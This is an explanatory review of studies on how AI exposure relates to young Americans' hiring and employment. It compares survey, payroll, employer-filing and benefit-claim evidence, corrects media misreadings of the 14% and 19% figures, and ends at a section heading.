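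TechInformed reported that the swapped labels in Figure 7 were corrected on 8 March. Until then, anyone who relied on them would have concluded that young people were having trouble getting work as cooks and bartenders while office hiring held up. The 14% estimate seems not to have changed, because Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Study Finds No AI Job Losses Yet* had already given that figure on publication day.

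That story's headline continued "But Young Worker Hiring Slows 14%," which leaves out that the fall applies only to the most exposed occupations. In the unexposed ones, young people were starting jobs at the same rate as before.

The Dutch site IO+ described the 14% as a drop "compared with unexposed sectors," but the percentage is relative to the exposed occupations' own rate in 2022. IO+ also claimed that AI was "actively suppressing future headcount growth," based on the weak link between exposure scores and official employment forecasts.

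The Australian site Switzer said Massenkoff and McCrory claim that young people entering exposed occupations are the only group in the US labor market with a detectable AI effect on hiring. Massenkoff and McCrory report hiring results for only two age bands, 22 to 25 and over 25, and do not say that AI caused the difference between them.

The blog readysaltedcode was careful about statistical significance but wrote that entry into highly exposed jobs "decreases by roughly half a percentage point per month." The half point is the total fall in the monthly rate at which workers aged 22 to 25 start these jobs. A 2% rate that fell by half a point every month would reach zero in four months.

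## Payroll records: the Stanford study of early-career employment

The Current Population Survey (CPS) includes too few young people to follow them in a single occupation. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, it has covered between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month since 2021. They instead used payroll records, which cover hundreds of thousands of workers in that age group. Their main result is about the number of young people employed, but the same records show how many were hired and how many left.

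### The payroll data

ADP runs payrolls for American firms that employ more than 26 million people. Its records list everyone on a firm's payroll each month, with their base pay and usually a job title. Workers don't have to remember or report a job change, so the survey errors that Massenkoff and McCrory warned about do not arise.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Otherwise, a firm that moved its payroll to ADP in 2024 would appear to have hired its entire staff that year. They counted full-time workers under 70, which left 3.5 to 5 million people a month. In the November 2025 version of the paper, the number aged 22 to 25 was between 250,000 and 350,000. For the 2026 version, they also built a smaller panel of firms that goes back to January 2018, to see what happened before the pandemic.

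ADP uses more than 7,000 standard job titles, and its researchers match each one to a government occupation code. The Stanford economists sorted the occupations into fifths by theoretical exposure (β). The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers and receptionists, and the next includes lawyers, financial analysts and graphic designers. Nurses, truck drivers and schoolteachers are in the middle fifth. Cooks, cashiers, electricians, cleaners and dishwashers are in the two least exposed fifths.

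These fifths contain very different numbers of workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the main results every month, gives each occupation the same weight regardless of how many people work in it. In November 2022, the most exposed fifth of occupations employed 38% of the workers in the dashboard's sample, and the least exposed fifth employed 6%.

### The 19% shortfall

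Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This report calls that gap the kept-pace shortfall.

In this example, only 11 of the 21 missing workers reflect a loss of existing jobs. The other 10 reflect growth that did not happen.

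The shortfall also counts some people twice, such as would-be bookkeepers who took restaurant jobs instead. In the extreme case, if all the growth in less exposed jobs came from such people, the fair benchmark would be no growth, and the shortfall would be 11%.

The two most exposed fifths of jobs employed 57% of young workers in November 2022, and their decline took about 6 points off total young employment. Growth in the three less exposed fifths offset only about 4 of those points. Total young employment fell by 1.9%, while employment of workers aged 35 to 40 grew by 11%.

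Even in the two most exposed fifths of jobs, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the totals. Employment at all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth and by 6% in the sample as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no sign of widespread job loss from AI.

The decline among young workers extends beyond a few large occupations. Their employment rose in about 60% of occupations in the fifth least exposed to AI, but in only about 30% of those in the most exposed fifth.

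The gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed jobs is also similar for young men and women. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that since ChatGPT's release, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs has shrunk by 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% a year for young men. Young women's employment also grew more slowly in the least exposed fifth, by 1.3% a year compared with 2.7% for young men. The gap between the two fifths is 5.8 percentage points a year for women and 5.2 for men. The larger difference between men and women is that more women work in exposed jobs.

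### From 13% to 16% to 19%

The three headline figures do not form a series, because the method changed between the second and the third:

| Version | Data up to | Headline | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Most and least exposed fifths, within the same firm |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Most and least exposed fifths, within the same firm |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Two most exposed fifths and the other three, across all firms |

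The 13% in the first version, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, came from a statistical model that compares young workers in exposed and unexposed jobs at the same firm in the same month. If a bank freezes all its hiring, both groups shrink and none of the decline is attributed to exposure. The 19% was calculated without a model, and the Stanford economists say they prefer it because it is simpler. By that measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025.

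The older measure had meanwhile become weaker. For the 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the way they match ADP's job titles to exposure scores and filled in many missing titles. They then repeated the within-firm calculation with the same restrictions on firms as in August 2025. The results are in log points, which are close to percentages when changes are small:

| Decline relative to the least exposed fifth | August 2025 version | August 2026 version |
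|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | 11.7 (significant) | 5.3 (not significant) |
| Second most exposed fifth | 10.5 (significant) | 12.8 (significant) |

The estimate for the most exposed fifth has more than halved, even though the new data cover eleven more months in which the simple gap widened. With looser restrictions that admit more firms, the estimate is 6.8 points and significant. With either set of restrictions, the decline is now larger in the second most exposed fifth than in the most exposed, which would be unexpected if more exposure to AI meant less hiring. β may not be precise enough to rank office jobs that finely.

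The within-firm results suggest that part of the 19% comes from differences between firms. Young workers in exposed jobs may be concentrated in firms where employment has grown slowly for all workers. But the model can also hide an effect of AI. If a firm uses AI to manage with fewer people in every kind of job, the model treats the reduction as a shock to the firm. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the sensitivity of these estimates raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern is due to AI.

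Filling in missing job titles also changed the simple figures. About 30% of records have no title, and in 2025 the Stanford economists left those workers out. They now use the worker's most recent known occupation or, if there is none, the next one that appears. With this method, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth was 12% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, compared with 8% lower without filling in titles.

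The pattern is the same either way, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, but a third of the decline in that fifth depends on the choice. Using job titles from later records may exaggerate declines, because it can add workers to the early months but not to the last one, which has no later records. This should affect all five groups, so some of the distortion probably cancels out in comparisons between them.

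Anthropic's March study cites a fall of 6% to 16% from the Stanford work. The two figures match different measures in the November 2025 version, rather than the ends of a margin of error. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 6% since late 2022, with no comparison group. The within-firm model estimated a 16% decline relative to the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also give the model's result as 15 log points, which is a fall of 14%. The 16% seems to be the same gap expressed as the least exposed group's gain relative to the most exposed group.

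The 19% figure has been used for two measures. In a July 2026 talk, *AI and Labor Market Trends*, Chandar (2026) said that employment of young workers had grown 19% more slowly in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. That comparison leaves out the middle three fifths and ends in April 2026. The kept-pace shortfall published a month later uses all five fifths and happens to be 19% too.

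### Fewer hires and fewer departures

The result closest to the March study is about whether the gap arose from fewer hires or more departures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when someone appears on a firm's payroll who was not there the month before, and a separation when someone disappears from it. They divide the twelve-month total of each by the number of workers a year earlier.

Since 2022 the separation rate of young workers has fallen in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and by at least as much in the most exposed. If firms had been dismissing large numbers of junior programmers and receptionists, the rate should have risen in the most exposed occupations, or at least fallen less. Hiring rates also fell in both groups, but a gap between them opened after 2022. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell behind because firms hired fewer beginners.

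Payroll records do not distinguish people who quit from people who were laid off, so layoffs could still have risen. Suppose that out of 100 young workers, 25 used to quit each year and 5 were laid off, and that now 17 quit and 8 are laid off. Departures have fallen from 30 to 25, although layoffs are up by 60%. The Stanford result shows that departures did not cause the gap in employment, but it does not rule out that some young workers were laid off because of AI.

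The count can also change when workers turn 26 and leave the age band, or when they move to a role in another exposure group. The Stanford economists measured both and found that neither had changed much.

They also considered the possibility that people start work at different ages in different occupations. Many cooks start before they are 22, while most financial analysts start after a degree, so nearly all of the analysts' first jobs fall in the 22-to-25 band. An equal cut in hiring across the whole economy would reduce the number of analysts in that band more than the number of cooks, even if AI had no effect.

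To test whether differences in starting age explain the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at groups in which people start work at similar ages regardless of their job's exposure to AI. They found a similar divergence both in occupations where few workers have degrees and among workers aged 18 to 21. The evidence for the younger group is weaker because the sample is smaller and its employment is more volatile. Still, starting ages alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

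### Automated and augmentative use

If AI is reducing the hiring of beginners, the effect should be stronger in occupations where people hand whole tasks to it. The Stanford economists tested this with data from the Anthropic Economic Index. They scored each occupation on automated, augmentative and overall use of AI, then estimated how employment growth varied with each score while holding the other two fixed.

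Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automated use, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. It was 1.6 points higher for each standard deviation increase in augmentative use, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The reduction associated with automated use was smaller at older ages, at 3.6 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and 0.6 points for those over 50. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster where augmentative use was higher.

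Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this age pattern their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting employment. It also supports Massenkoff and McCrory's decision to give automated use more weight. When the Stanford economists replaced the March 2025 usage data with three later releases, the estimate for automated use was 8.4 points, and augmentative use still had no significant link with young workers' employment.

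However, employment may have held up in occupations with a high augmentative share for reasons other than the kind of AI use, because they differ in many other ways from occupations with a high automated share. In the March 2025 data, occupations with a high augmentative share include chief executives, registered nurses and general maintenance workers. Those with a high automated share include accountants and receptionists. Few people aged 22 to 25 are chief executives, and a hospital's need for nurses has little to do with how nurses use Claude.

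Young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations also fell more in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce. It fell by about 19% in those states, and least in the states with the lowest use. This comparison has a similar weakness, because states that adopt AI early probably also have more technology firms and more remote work. The firms in ADP's records are anonymous, so the Stanford economists could not check directly whether firms that use AI hire fewer young people than other firms.

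### Software developers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in software, the best-known example, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late 2022 peak by September 2025, while employment of older developers kept growing. Customer service followed a similar pattern, although the work is very different. Both patterns persisted in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's July 2026 update, which describes large declines among the youngest developers and modest ones among those slightly older. Among home health aides, whose work is physical and personal, employment grew fastest in the youngest group.

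The result extends beyond software jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed all computer occupations, the gap in young employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths went from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points. Most young workers in exposed jobs do office, sales and administrative work, where the decline is about as large.

### Little change in pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay grew at similar rates in more and less exposed jobs at every age, although beginners' pay might be expected to fall if firms want fewer of them.

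Average pay can mislead because a firm that stops hiring beginners is left with longer-serving staff who earn more. The Stanford economists therefore also looked separately at workers who stayed at the same firm and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was also true of older workers. Among young recruits, starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure.

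Software developers are a partial exception. After ChatGPT's release, the pay of those aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than that of older developers, although the difference has since shrunk. Firms may have cut back mainly on hiring the lowest-paid young developers, which would raise the group's average pay. Or fewer young people may have been available for these jobs, so employers had to pay them more. The second explanation would mean that employment fell partly because of a smaller supply of workers, but it fits only this occupation.

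The pay data are less complete than the employment data because they leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and company shares. These are largest in well-paid exposed jobs, and employers can cut them more easily than salaries. Employers are generally slow to change base pay, so the lack of a pay effect is weak evidence that demand for beginners has held up.

### The March study and the Stanford payroll study compared

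Both studies concern Americans aged 22 to 25, and both find that exposed occupations have fallen behind since ChatGPT's release. They differ in almost everything else:

| | March study | Stanford payroll study |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Household survey | Payrolls of a fixed set of firms |
| Outcome | Young people starting a job each month | Young people employed full-time |
| Exposed group | Top quarter of workers by observed exposure | Top two fifths of occupations by β |
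| Comparison group | The 30% of workers with a score of zero | The other three fifths of occupations |
| Result | Job starts 14% below 2022, averaged over the period | Employment 19% below the benchmark in June 2026 |

The most important difference is between a flow and a stock. Suppose exposed occupations employ 100 young people, 4% of those jobs end each month, and firms replace everyone who leaves. Then hiring drops by 14% and stays there, so firms take on 3.44 people a month instead of 4:

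| Time since the cut | Young people employed |
|---|---|
| At the start | 100 |
| One year | 94.6 |
| Two years | 91.3 |
| Three years | 89.2 |
| Eventually | 86 |

Employment is about 5% lower after one year and 9% lower after two. As at the bookkeeping firm, employment never falls by a larger percentage than hiring does, because fewer people leave as the group shrinks.

Both results could be roughly right, even though 19% is more than the maximum of 14%. The 14% is an average, and the fall in job starts had probably become larger by the end of the period. As an illustration, in the invented yearly rates used earlier to explain that average, job starts were 25% below their 2022 level by 2025. If they had stayed there in the first half of 2026, the same arithmetic would put employment 16% lower by June.

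The findings also agree on timing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that in a February 2026 update with the broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024, the year the March study's two lines diverge. The lab adds that factors other than AI probably caused the earlier declines.

The employment figures come from separate sources, so chance in one sample or an error in one set of records is unlikely to explain both results. But the exposure measures are not independent, because both studies use β and both use Claude conversations to measure automated use. If β wrongly ranks an occupation as exposed, both results can be distorted. Both studies also cover the same years, so anything else that hurt young office workers after 2022 would appear in both.

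The Stanford economists repeated their analysis with five exposure scores other than β, including one published in 2018 and one based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. With each score, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13%. The pattern therefore does not depend on one ranking, but this does not rule out a shared cause other than AI, because all of these scores put office work near the top.

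### How well ADP's firms represent the country

The payroll sample is large but not random. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that it contains too many large firms and very few with under ten employees. It also has too much manufacturing and wholesale trade and too few shops, hotels and restaurants. Exposed occupations are heavily over-represented. About 66% of the young women and 51% of the young men in the sample work in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, compared with 41% and 34% in national survey data.

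Keeping the set of firms fixed also has a drawback, because it leaves out every firm founded after January 2021 and every firm that closed before June 2026. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3% after ChatGPT's release, about twice the national rate of 3.1%. If young people who would once have joined a large company now work for new businesses, the payroll data show a fall in youth employment even though these people have jobs. The Stanford economists found a similar pattern when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP's records include few new and very small businesses in any case.

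A better check is the American Community Survey (ACS), an annual household survey by the Census Bureau. It covers workers in firms of every size and has far more respondents than the CPS, although its latest data are for 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth among young workers from 2022 to 2024 in the fifths of jobs most and least exposed to AI. Growth in the most exposed fifth was 13 percentage points lower in the ADP data and 2 points lower in the ACS. The ACS estimate has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the national gap could have been zero.

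Differences in the kind of worker covered do not explain this. When the Stanford economists limited the ACS to full-time employees, as in the payroll data, the gap stayed at 2 points. They then compared the two sources by sector:

| Sector | ADP | ACS |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 | −21 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −11 | −5 |
| Leisure and other services | −8 | −1 |
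| Education, health and public administration | −7 | +25 |
| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | −4 | +6 |

*Growth of young employment in the most exposed fifth minus growth in the least exposed fifth, 2022 to 2024, in percentage points.*

The ADP and ACS data agree closely in professional, information and financial services. This agreement is the main evidence from outside ADP for the payroll result, because much of the office work that people do with AI is in that sector. But the ACS estimate is imprecise, and the true gap could be from 7 to 35 points.

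The two sources conflict completely in education, health and public administration, where the ACS shows exposed young workers doing much better than unexposed ones. Some of that may be an artifact, because in 2024 the Census Bureau changed its population estimates, mainly to count immigration better, and this altered each respondent's weight. The Bureau advises against comparing totals from before and after the change. When the Stanford economists counted respondents without weights, the national gap in the ACS widened from 2 to 5 points.

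That still leaves a large difference from ADP's 13 points, and the mix of sectors accounts for little of it. Weighting ADP's five sector gaps by the sectors' actual shares of young employment, instead of their shares in ADP's sample, lowers the average only from 13 points to about 11. Most of the difference must therefore lie within sectors, between the firms in ADP's sample and other employers in the same line of business. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the possibility that young people were moving from established companies to newer or smaller ones, which would produce this pattern.

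They conclude that the direction of the result probably holds for the country but that its size may be specific to their sample, and they warn against applying the 19% to the whole economy. The ACS comparison also stops in 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths in the payroll data then grew from 13 points to about 20 by mid-2026, so more than a third of it appeared after the ACS comparison ends.

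## Other official statistics: graduates, employers' filings and benefit claims

ADP's records cover only the firms that use its payroll service, so they can't show whether young people fared worse across the country or only at those firms. State governments hold much fuller records, because employers must report each worker's earnings every quarter for unemployment insurance. New and very small firms, which are scarce in ADP's data, have to file too. The Census Bureau links these filings to workers' ages and employers' industries to produce its Quarterly Workforce Indicators.

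### Employers' filings

In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used these indicators to track the hiring of workers aged 22 to 24. The filings record workers' employers but not their occupations, so Tucker ranked industries within each state by their exposure to AI and compared the most exposed fifth with the rest. This method assigns an insurer's accountants and cleaners the same exposure.

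In the most exposed fifth of industries, the number of young people hired fell right after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. Over the next ten quarters, to mid-2025, young people's employment in these industries fell by 12% after statistical adjustments, while employment in less exposed industries remained stable. Tucker attributes most of the lost employment to the fall in hiring. Young workers' earnings also grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries than in the least exposed.

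Tucker's result is the best evidence that the payroll finding is not peculiar to ADP's clients. In the Stanford payroll study, employment of young workers in exposed jobs in July 2025 was 15% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the comparison group, which is close to Tucker's figure for almost the same date. The American Community Survey had shown a much smaller national gap up to 2024, and a large gap only in professional, information and financial services. Tucker's most exposed industries are also mostly in a few sectors, but Tucker found that exposure went with weaker hiring of young workers in most of the economy.

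By early 2025 the hiring rate in the most exposed industries had largely recovered, but employment in them had shrunk. Because the rate is hires divided by employment, it can rise without any increase in hiring. Suppose an industry has 1,000 young workers, 10% of them leave each quarter, and firms replace all 100. If firms then cut hiring to 88 a quarter and keep it there, the hiring rate drops from 10% to 8.8%. After ten quarters only about 920 young workers remain, so the same 88 hires make a rate of about 9.5%, although firms still hire 12 fewer people a quarter than before.

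This problem affects the hiring rates in the Stanford payroll study but not the March study's job start rate, because that rate's denominator is all young workers, not just those in exposed jobs.

Tucker's timing is harder to explain as an effect of AI. Hiring began to fall in the winter of 2022, whereas the two lines in the March study diverge only in 2024. Few firms could have given junior work to a language model that winter, which is why SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* calls the early start of the decline "somewhat surprising". Managers may have paused hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or something else may have reduced hiring in the same industries at that time.

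Tucker added a third comparison, with older workers in the same industries, to separate industry-wide problems from those specific to beginners. Young people's employment, hiring and separations seem to have started shifting around the beginning of the pandemic, and Tucker suggests remote work and rising education levels as possible reasons. But young people's hiring into new jobs and their hiring as replacements for people who had left both dropped abruptly relative to older workers when ChatGPT was released.

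Tucker also estimated the effect of unexpected interest rate changes. They may account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment by mid-2025, but Tucker found no evidence that they explain the rapid drop in hiring.

### Graduates in the summer of 2026

New graduates look for work at the same time every year, so a shortage of first jobs should be easiest to see among them in summer. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses Current Population Survey (CPS) data through August 2026 to look for such a shortage. It covers people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree but no higher qualification and were no longer studying. In previous years, this group's unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in other months.

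Fairlie and Wu thought 2026 might be the first year when enough workplaces used AI for its effect on graduates to be visible. Some business leaders expected a large effect. Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that that year's graduates could face their highest unemployment in years, even without a recession.

Unemployment among recent graduates rose in June 2026 and then began to fall, as in other years, and the summer rate did not jump compared with the previous four summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to the rate for older graduates, who have similar qualifications but more experience, or for young people without degrees, who are just as new to work but tend to do jobs that are less exposed to AI.

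Fairlie and Wu widened the definition of unemployment to include graduates who want a job but are not looking for one, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed." Including them adds nearly two percentage points to the graduates' unemployment rate, but this wider rate did not rise significantly in summer 2026 either.

They also tested whether unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations more exposed to AI or better suited to remote work, and report some evidence of a link with remote work. The exposure test is weak for this age group because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job.

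SIEPR's figures look worse, with unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points from three years earlier. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting point, since early 2023 was an unusually good time to look for work. Fairlie and Wu warn that choosing a base year is difficult because the pandemic disrupted the labor market so much. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young workers without degrees, and that 85% of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly. In another post in the series, the institute names a depressed hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties.

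### Why fewer job starts need not raise unemployment

Fairlie and Wu's result does not directly contradict the March study's 14% fall in job starts, because graduates who miss out on an exposed job may take other work or go back to studying. Those who go back are no longer in Fairlie and Wu's sample.

The number of people affected is also small. In the middle case worked out earlier, 1,000 young workers start 34 fewer exposed jobs in a year, or about three a month. If every missing start left someone unemployed for three months, eight or nine of the 1,000 would be out of work at any time because of the fall in hiring, which would raise the unemployment rate by about 0.9 points. The true effect should be smaller, since many of these people would find other work sooner. But it could be larger for graduates, who go into exposed jobs more often than other young people.

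The CPS could easily miss a rise of that size. If a quarter of the roughly 5,500 people aged 22 to 25 in each month's survey are graduates who have finished studying, Fairlie and Wu have data on about 1,400 people a month. With an unemployment rate of around 7%, chance alone could move the difference between two summers by more than a percentage point. Their result is good evidence against the kind of surge Fink feared, but it is little evidence for or against a fall in hiring as modest as the one in the March study.

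Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed traced the shortfall to people entering the labor force, such as students who have just finished college. They measured how many entrants found a job in their first month instead of becoming unemployed. Among young entrants, the rate of finding work in the most exposed occupations had fallen by more than three percentage points since its peak in November 2023. The rate held steady only for the least exposed occupations. They compared this pattern with past business cycles and concluded that it was not typical of them.

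They found no increase in the number of young workers in exposed occupations who lost or left a job and became unemployed. The fall in young people's employment came mainly from fewer of them moving straight from outside the labor force into exposed jobs.

### Anthropic's July update

According to Lichtenberg, McCrory repeated the March study's comparison with newer government data in a July 2026 essay on X and again found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers. The national unemployment rate was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people.

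McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged." No occupation in the O*NET database consists entirely of tasks that Claude handles, and complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its errors. That could explain why firms keep their experienced staff. The explanation is less reassuring for beginners, whose work often consists of simpler tasks.

McCrory also reported slower hiring of young workers in exposed jobs, but Lichtenberg gives no figure, so it is unclear whether the fall is now larger than 14%. A slowdown that continued into 2026 would be harder to explain as a return to normal after the 2022 hiring boom.

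### Benefit claims in California

Claims for unemployment benefits record layoffs more directly than the unemployment rate does. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses the claims that people file with the state after losing a job through no fault of their own. Claimants choose their previous occupation from a list, so the researchers can sort them by exposure to AI.

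Hyman and colleagues used two scores: theoretical exposure (β) and an early measure of how often people use Claude for an occupation's tasks. They called the top quarter of scores high exposure and the bottom quarter low exposure. As a check, they replaced the Claude measure with the March study's observed exposure, and the results did not change.

From January 2019 to May 2026, excluding the pandemic surge, claims from high-, middle- and low-exposure occupations moved roughly in parallel. High-exposure occupations made up 30.3% of claims in 2023 to 2025, up from 27.8% in 2017 to 2019, but Hyman and colleagues found no statistically significant increase. The state total has changed little since. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), which extends the series monthly, shows about 49,800 claims from high-exposure occupations in October 2026 as measured by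 β, 1.3% fewer than in September.

Some groups did worse. Among people with a bachelor's degree, monthly claims from high-exposure occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from these occupations rose by more than 50% and remained elevated. Information and professional services saw similar increases.

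Most of the increase among graduates came within eight months of ChatGPT's release, which is very early for AI to have caused it. Technology firms were then cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. In the Bay Area, the average AI exposure of claimants began to rise several months before ChatGPT was released. Hyman and colleagues accept that the initial rise probably reflects the aftermath of the pandemic. They find it harder to explain the high claims in 2025 and 2026 this way, but they do not confidently attribute the increase to AI.

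They also checked whether benefit claims could reveal layoffs caused by AI, using claims from workers at six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. These workers had been filing about 100 claims a week, and claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly among people from high-exposure occupations. About 58% of the affected workers filed claims within ten weeks. Large layoffs are therefore visible in the records when researchers know which employers to check, but a few such events would not be noticeable in a state total of about 50,000 high-exposure claims a month.

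Benefit claims are a poor guide for the March study's age group. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise among younger claimants from exposed occupations, and they say this is unsurprising because young people are less likely to claim. Many have not worked long enough to qualify. Graduates whom no firm has hired cannot appear in these records because they have not been laid off.

The increases among graduates and in technology therefore come mostly from older workers. They do not contradict the finding that young people in exposed occupations have fared worse because of reduced hiring, but they suggest that layoffs have been part of the adjustment for some experienced staff, even though the Stanford payroll study found no gap in employment growth between more and less exposed workers at those ages.

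### Employment of coders

The choice of exposure score matters less for programmers than for most workers. Crane and Soto (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found in *AI and Coder Employment* that only about half of the employment in the most exposed fifth by β is also in the most exposed fifth by Claude use. But both measures put over 98% of coders in the top fifth, so Crane and Soto looked for an effect of AI among coders first.

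Crane and Soto used CPS data on coders of all ages from January 2015 to January 2026. They defined coders as people in occupations where O*NET rates programming as an important skill. The group includes software developers, web developers and database administrators, and makes up about 3.7% of American employment. Crane and Soto adjusted the figures to match the official count of jobs from a survey of employers, because total employment has grown more slowly in the CPS than in that survey since the pandemic. Without the adjustment, job growth would seem to have slowed in many occupations.

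| Where coders work | Annual growth before ChatGPT | Annual growth since |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Industries where coders are over 10% of staff | 6.1% | −0.1% |
| Other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% |

These figures could reflect a slump in the industries that employ coders rather than a change in demand for coders specifically. About a third of coders work for firms that design computer systems, mostly under contract for other companies. If those firms lost business, they would need fewer accountants and receptionists as well as coders.

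To separate the two, Crane and Soto split the growth of coder employment, *g*, into two parts:

*g* = Σ *s*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ) + Σ *s*ᵢ*g*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the share of coders who work in industry *i*, *c*ᵢ is the growth of coder employment in that industry, and *g*ᵢ is the growth of its total employment. The second sum is how fast coder employment would have grown if coders had remained a constant share of every industry's staff. The first sum is the part of the growth that is specific to coders.

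Suppose that 60% of coders work in software services, where employment grows by 1%, and 40% in banking, where it grows by 3%. The benchmark for growth in coder employment is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8%. If coder employment grows by only 0.5%, the 1.3-point shortfall is specific to coders. Crane and Soto leave coders out when they calculate each industry's growth, so that a fall in coder employment does not also lower the benchmark.

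With this adjustment, Crane and Soto estimate that coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before. A downturn in the technology industry therefore cannot explain most of the slowdown, unless firms in a downturn cut coders before other staff, as they might if they had hired too many in 2021 and 2022. Without the adjustment, the slowdown is still 3.3 points a year when Crane and Soto leave out 2022 and 2023. But coder employment in early 2026 was fairly close to the level implied by its 2016 to 2019 trend.

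Crane and Soto also caution that some people may do the same work as before under a job title that no longer counts as coding, and that cheaper software could eventually increase demand for coders. They did not separate beginners from experienced coders. Slow overall growth is consistent with the payroll records, in which employment of the youngest developers fell while that of older developers kept rising.

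### France and Canada

French records show a pattern like the American one. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Departures had fallen too. Firms that reported heavy use of AI did not differ significantly from others in total employment. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the age group as 21 to 29 and the loss as 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations and links it to how easily people can do those jobs from home. In June, the French Treasury (DG Trésor) had noted an apparent slowdown in young people's employment but considered it too early to determine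 AI's total effect.

Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics, a news site, reported in November 2026 that youth hiring had also fallen in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI. In the March study, by contrast, young Americans kept starting unexposed jobs at about the same rate.

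### What each source measures

| Outcome | Source | Who it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | March study | Ages 22–25 | Job starts in exposed occupations down 14% |
| Hiring | Tucker | Ages 22–24 | Fewer hires in exposed industries |
| Hiring | Atkinson and Yamco | Entrants aged 20–24 | Fewer go straight into exposed jobs |
| Hiring | Bergeaud and colleagues | Young people in France | Permanent hires down more in exposed occupations |
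| Employment | Stanford payroll study | Ages 22–25 | 19% below the benchmark |
| Employment | Tucker | Ages 22–24 | Down 12% in exposed industries |
| Employment | Crane and Soto | Coders of all ages | Growth about 3 points a year slower |
| Unemployment | Fairlie and Wu | Graduates aged 22–25 | No significant rise in summer 2026 |
| Unemployment | McCrory's July update | Exposed workers | No relative rise |
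| Layoffs | Hyman and colleagues | Benefit claimants in California | Flat statewide, up among graduates and in technology |

According to all the American sources, young people are getting fewer jobs in AI-exposed work, but this has not noticeably raised unemployment. In the three that separate hiring from departures for young workers (Tucker; Atkinson and Yamco; and the Stanford payroll study), reduced hiring accounts for most of the gap in employment.

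These sources are less independent than their number suggests. The March study, Atkinson and Yamco, Fairlie and Wu, and Crane and Soto all use the CPS, so a fault in that survey could affect all four. Tucker's employer filings and ADP's payrolls are separate records, so their agreement on the size of the fall in young people's employment is stronger evidence.

The sources differ most on when the decline began. Tucker finds that hiring fell immediately after November 2022. Atkinson and Yamco date the decline among young entrants from a peak a year later, and the March study shows no clear gap until 2024.

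## Company records and economic theory: why beginners might be hired less

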